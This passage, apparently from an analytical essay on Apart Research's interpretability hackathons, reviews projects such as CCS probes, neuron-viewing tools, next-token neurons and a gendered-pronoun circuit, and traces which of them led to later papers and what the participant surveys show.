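The first term penalizes inconsistency, which occurs when the two probabilities don't add up to 1. The second keeps the probe from assigning 50% to everything. If both probabilities are 0.5, the first term is 0 but the second is 0.25. If they are 0.9 and 0.1, the two terms add up to only 0.01.

The hackathon team added another term, which the results post calls a "reward internal coherence confidence regularizer" but doesn't explain. An extra term may make the probe more accurate, but a low loss doesn't guarantee that the probe has found truth, because any property that reliably takes opposite values for the two answers can satisfy the original terms. Even an accurate probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it to answer.

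In *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang later tried other improvements to CCS and investigated why it performs poorly on models that predict one token at a time, such as GPT-2. Laurito, Belrose and colleagues (2025) describe a ready-made software package for CCS in *CCS-Lib*.

### The two visual tools

Levoso and colleagues built Interactive Layerscope because they didn't know which neuron to enter into Nanda's interactive version of Neuroscope. Their tool plots the activation of every neuron in a layer for a text the user chooses. Their example shows layer 7 as the model processes a list of powers of ten. A user can hover over the plot to find the most active neurons, then study those individually.

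The tool had timed out by the time Nanda tried it, and the entry didn't include the notebook needed to run it. He thought a view of the whole layer was useful, but wanted a clear example of what someone could discover with it. He also suggested adjusting for some neurons being generally much more active than others. Without that adjustment, the tallest peaks may reflect the neurons' usual activity more than their response to the text. A team member later posted a link to the notebook in a comment.

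The web app by Heimersheim and Ng lets users enter a prompt, see the predicted next token and view attention patterns. Unlike Layerscope, it can also test which parts of a model affect its output, using activation patching. The default prompts contain the name "Alex Hart" or "Alex Carroll" and end with "Alex", so the model has to predict the surname. The app copies values from the Carroll run into the Hart run, one place at a time, and draws a heat map of how strongly the model still favors "Hart".

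One judge called the app a fun tool but found its colours confusing, because dark blue meant that patching had no effect. The app plots the remaining logit difference, so a patch that does nothing leaves a large positive value, which appears dark blue. The judge would have preferred white for no effect and a scale on which a full effect equals 1 or −1. The other judge thought the app needed a stronger server. Its menu goes up to GPT-2 Medium, but a warning tells users to patch only models with fewer than four layers because of memory limits. Even GPT-2 Small is over that limit, with 12 layers.

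The copy of Heimersheim and Ng's *Trafo Mech Int playground* on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and apps, has stopped working and shows a runtime error. The code is public, so someone with the right software could still run the app on their own computer.

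## Evidence from the publication record: which projects led to papers

Teams stated on the January entry form whether anyone on the team wanted to work towards publishing the project. Five answered yes, eight maybe and two no. Alignment Jam's event page gives only the counts, but the question appears on the page for the pronoun project, which Mathwin submitted under the username cmathw. Mathwin's team answered maybe.

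These answers are weak evidence of commitment. A team could answer "yes" with just one keen member, even the soft-prompt team of nine, and answering "maybe" didn't commit a team to anything.

Of the four winning projects, Miller and Neo's led to a paper that extends it. Lo, another winner, later published on a different question. Other researchers used Mathwin and Corlouer's pronoun task in their own work. The fourth winner, the soft-prompt project, appears not to have led to a paper, and it is unclear whether any of the other 11 entries led to one.

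### What activates a next-token neuron

Miller and Neo had not determined what activates neuron 892 or whether other models have similar neurons. Neo, Cohen and Barez took up both questions in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024). They call these neurons next-token neurons, and credit Geva and colleagues (2022) with identifying neurons tied to particular tokens before Miller and Neo isolated the one for " an".

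Their method has five steps:

1. For every neuron in the last five layers of GPT-2 Large, find the token with which it has the highest congruence. Keep the 40 highest-scoring neurons in each layer.
2. Run 10,000 texts from the Pile through the model and keep the 20 that activate a neuron most. Shorten each from the beginning, as long as the neuron keeps at least 80% of its activation.
3. For each text, take the dot product of every earlier attention head's output with the neuron's input weights. Count a head as active if its score is more than two standard deviations above the mean.
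4. Pick heads that are active on 25–75% of the texts. Show GPT-4 the texts with and without activity, and ask what distinguishes them.
5. Give GPT-4 only this explanation and ten new texts, and have it predict where the head will be active.

One head that feeds the neuron for "as" is active in phrases like "as early as" and "as high as", but not in "such as" or "so long as". The neuron for "number", in the same layer as neuron 892, receives input from one head in phrases like "peaked at number one" and from another in phrases like "passport number". A next-token neuron can therefore serve several contexts, with different heads responding to each.

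How well do the explanations hold up in general? Neo and colleagues scored them with

score = ½ × (correct "active" predictions / all "active" predictions + correct "inactive" predictions / all "inactive" predictions)

If GPT-4 labels five texts active, four of them correctly, and five inactive, three of them correctly, the score is ½ × (0.8 + 0.6) = 0.7. Random guessing would average about 0.5. The mean for GPT-2 Large was 0.575, and it hardly changed when GPT-4 was given 10 or 30 texts instead of 20 (0.571 and 0.565). So a typical explanation was only slightly better than chance, and the clear examples above are among the higher-scoring ones.

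The problem may lie partly with GPT-4 rather than the heads. Some heads were active only when the text repeated an earlier phrase, and GPT-4 did not identify this pattern, perhaps because each text repeated a different phrase. The scores were still higher than for randomly chosen neurons, both in two smaller versions of GPT-2 and in two models from another family, Pythia. These results partly provide the replication on other models that Nanda had wanted.

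Neo and colleagues also ablated individual heads by setting their output to zero, then measured the probability of the neuron's token. It fell more on texts where the head had been active than on texts where it had not. The difference is very unlikely to be chance (p = 2.09 × 10⁻²³ for GPT-2 Large), but the drop was small relative to the original probability. The drop may be small because other heads perform the same function or compensate when one is removed.

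Zeroing a head also changes the input to every later component that reads its output, so the test doesn't show that the effect passes through the next-token neuron. Testing that would require ablating the neuron, as Nanda had asked of the original project.

### Lo's paper on relearned concepts

In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) asked whether a model can recover a concept after losing the neurons that represent it. They trained small language models to recognise names of people, places and organisations, removed the half of the neurons most associated with place names, and retrained the models.

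The F1 score of DistilBERT, one of these models, fell from 0.937 to 0.034 after the deletion and returned to 0.915 after only two passes through the training data. F1 combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. The concept tended to reappear in earlier layers, in neurons that had already responded to something similar. Deleting neurons may therefore be a poor way to remove dangerous knowledge from a model that someone could train further.

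This is a different question from the one Lo worked on at the hackathon, but Lo and colleagues used a similar technique. To measure how much a neuron had changed, they compared word vectors for the tokens that activated it most.

One paper's acknowledgements thank Kran for organising the interpretability hackathon and state that Apart Lab, Apart Research's fellowship programme, supported the project. Neo and colleagues' paper, the one that extends a hackathon project, doesn't mention the hackathon in its acknowledgements. Counting acknowledgements would therefore be a misleading way to judge what the hackathon led to.

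### The pronoun task

Mathwin and Corlouer's report seems to have remained a hackathon report. *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT‑2*, published in 2025, still cites the hackathon entry page. The citation lists Kran, Nanda and Fazl Barez of Apart Research as authors alongside the two participants named on that page, but it is unclear what these three contributed.

The ACDC paper made early use of the project's prompts and baseline, and cited the team's checks on the circuit. The circuit served as early evidence that ACDC could help with new research. The paper also linked the role of " is" to a pattern that later work named the summarization motif, in which a model gathers information at an intermediate token before using it.

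This reuse involved people from the hackathon, however. Stefan Heimersheim, who had built one of the January web apps, co-wrote the ACDC paper, and Mathwin commented on a draft.

Later researchers mostly reused the prompts and searched for their own circuits. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) used the pronoun task as one of four standard tests for a new search method. ACDC tests connections one at a time, while Edge Pruning learns which to keep by considering them all at once. Bhaskar and colleagues filled the sentence templates from the original notebook with the 1,000 most popular names for baby boys and for baby girls in 2000. This gave them 150 examples for finding a circuit, 150 for validation and 378 for testing. Earlier researchers had usually tested a circuit on the same examples they had used to find it, which can make it look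 better than it is.

They also changed the baseline, replacing the name with one from another randomly chosen example instead of with "That person". This addresses much of Nanda's objection to the original baseline, though the random name may not be of the opposite gender.

Bhaskar and colleagues misspell Mathwin as "Athwin" in their citation. They also state that the original project used only five examples, which conflicts with the 100 in the ACDC paper. Perhaps the notebook contained five and the team had a larger set elsewhere, but that is a guess.

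By 2025 the task had become routine enough that a paper could use it without citing the project it came from. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) applied the task to models as large as Llama 3.1-8B, using a dataset of the same construction and size as Bhaskar and colleagues'. It cites the ACDC and Edge Pruning papers but not Mathwin and Corlouer, so citation counts understate the project's influence on later work.

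Haider and colleagues' results also allow a rough check on the original circuit. Their method can remove whole MLP layers, and on GPT-2 it kept only layers 0, 3 and 7 of the 12. All three are among the six that the ACDC paper had singled out for this task (0, 3, 5, 7, 10 and 11). This is encouraging but not strong evidence, since three layers picked at random would all fall within the six about 9% of the time. The method also removed the MLPs in layers 10 and 11, which is harder to reconcile with the original circuit because the ACDC paper had found that they had the largest direct effect on the output. The two studies used different methods and baselines, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

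In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) credit Mathwin and colleagues for the task and use it to look inside individual heads and MLPs. They split each component's weights into separate directions and learn which ones the model needs. Some directions consistently push the output towards " he" or " she", and scaling them up or down changes the model's prediction. If one head can contain several such mechanisms, a circuit made of whole heads, like the one from the hackathon, describes the model's computation only coarsely.

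Veloso and Schütze (2026), in *GKnow*, built a set of 91,490 prompts about gender and used 6,992 of them in their experiments. They cite the hackathon report for prompts like "Mary is nice, isn't" and the convention of treating a name as factual information about gender. They searched for new circuits in two larger models, Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-7B. Circuits found with names recovered the least performance on other gender tasks, while circuits found with words like "sister" recovered the most. A circuit found with a name like "Dave" may therefore reveal less about how a model represents gender in general than the popularity of the task suggests.

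The main finding was that circuits for gender stereotypes ("the nurse") and for facts about gender ("the woman") overlapped heavily, and that removing the neurons most responsible for stereotypes also damaged the models' ability to predict the correct pronoun for words like "woman".

*Beyond Patching* (2026) also has models predict "he" or "she", but its prompts are about occupations and are based on older tests of gender bias rather than on work from the hackathon. A shared label such as "gender bias" or "gendered pronouns" is not enough to connect a paper to the hackathon.

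### Tools and soft prompts

The visual tools have no clear successor either. Later in 2023, Apart Research released its own tool for inspecting MLP neurons. *DeepDecipher* (Garde, Kran and Barez, 2023) describes it as a way to make the results of advanced interpretability methods easy to access. The tool serves a similar purpose to Interactive Layerscope, but none of its authors had worked on either of the January tools.

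A lack of follow-up from the soft-prompt team is easy to understand. Guy Dar, one of its members, was already first author on a 2022 paper about interpreting transformers through their embedding space, and someone with an existing line of research may treat a hackathon as a weekend side project.

### The November 2022 hackathon

Two of the four winning projects from Apart Research's previous interpretability hackathon also led to papers, and each paper addressed a question close to its project's original one.

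Alex Foote had written an algorithm that removes words from a text until it finds the shortest string that still activates a neuron. It then replaces the remaining words one by one to see which changes matter. This work grew into *Neuron to Graph* (2023). Apart Research hosts the code on its GitHub page, where the description still mentions pruning and diversifying inputs. In the January line of work, Neo and colleagues modelled their instructions for GPT-4 on those in Foote's paper and shortened their texts only from the beginning. Nanda had pointed out to Foote that cutting from the end is meaningless in a GPT-style model, because words after the point where a neuron activates can't affect it.

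The other project, by Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier and two teammates, tested ROME, a method for editing single facts in a language model. After an edit to make it place the Louvre in Rome, the model completed "Louvre is cool. Barack Obama is from" with "Rome". The standard measure of side effects missed this kind of error, so the team proposed a stricter one. The project became a 2023 paper on detecting failed edits, which included an improved benchmark.

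| Winner | Hackathon | Later paper | Relation to the project | Co-authors from Apart Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foote | November 2022 | Neuron to Graph (2023) | Extends it | Kran, Barez |
| Hoelscher-Obermaier's team | November 2022 | Benchmark for failed edits (2023) | Extends it | Kran, Barez |
| Neo | January 2023 | Heads and next-token neurons (2024) | Extends it | Barez |
| Lo | January 2023 | Relearned concepts (2024) | Different question | Barez |

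Two winners from each hackathon later published with Apart Research, although the November event had ten more entries. Barez co-authored all four papers, Shay Cohen of the University of Edinburgh co-authored three, and Nanda co-authored *Neuron to Graph*.

### The weekend or the mentoring?

The hackathon weekends alone probably don't explain the papers, since the same senior researcher was on every one. Neo and colleagues' experiments go far beyond what a team could do in 48 hours, and Lo's paper needed a new question, several rounds of retraining and support from a fellowship. The hackathon may have mainly helped Apart Research find people worth supporting.

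But mentoring doesn't fully explain which projects became papers either. Apart Research presumably preferred to support people who were both capable and eager to continue, and they were the most likely to publish anyway. The pronoun project is a counterexample, because it did not become a paper even though Kran, Barez and Nanda are all listed as authors on the report. Separating the effect of mentoring from that of selection would require a comparison with equally promising participants who received no further support.

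The events did keep some people involved. Apart Research's *The Interpretability Hackathon*, the page for the November event, lists an entry by Mathwin on how another GPT-2 model predicts which person a sentence will name next, and a prize-winning Connect Four project by an Israeli team. Five of that team's six members returned in January for the soft-prompt project. Half of the winning teams in January therefore had at least one member with hackathon experience, so their results reflect more than one weekend of practice.

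Poupart, Neo, Hoelscher-Obermaier and Imene Kerboua later wrote a post together on detecting adversarial attacks, which is listed on LessWrong's *Apart Research* page. Neo and Hoelscher-Obermaier had won prizes at different hackathons, and Poupart had entered the January one without winning. Counting only prizewinners' papers would miss collaborations like this.

### Apart Research's surveys

Apart Research has also asked participants about their plans. After its first hackathon, which was on language models and had 15 participants, it reported that the probability of participants working in alignment had risen by an average of 12.5%. Apart Research didn't specify whether the increase was relative or in percentage points. Someone who started at 40% would rise to 45% if it was relative, or to 52.5% if it was in percentage points.

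The figures for November 2022 are clearer. Among 28 survey respondents, the average stated chance of working on interpretability rose from 52.5% to 60%. On average, they rated their likelihood of telling friends interested in AI safety about the event at 9 out of 10.

About 70 people submitted projects in November, so at least about 60% of them did not respond. Those who enjoyed the weekend may have been more likely to reply, and enthusiasm right after an event can fade. Respondents' average starting estimate of their chance of working on interpretability was already above 50%, so many of them might have entered the field without the hackathon.
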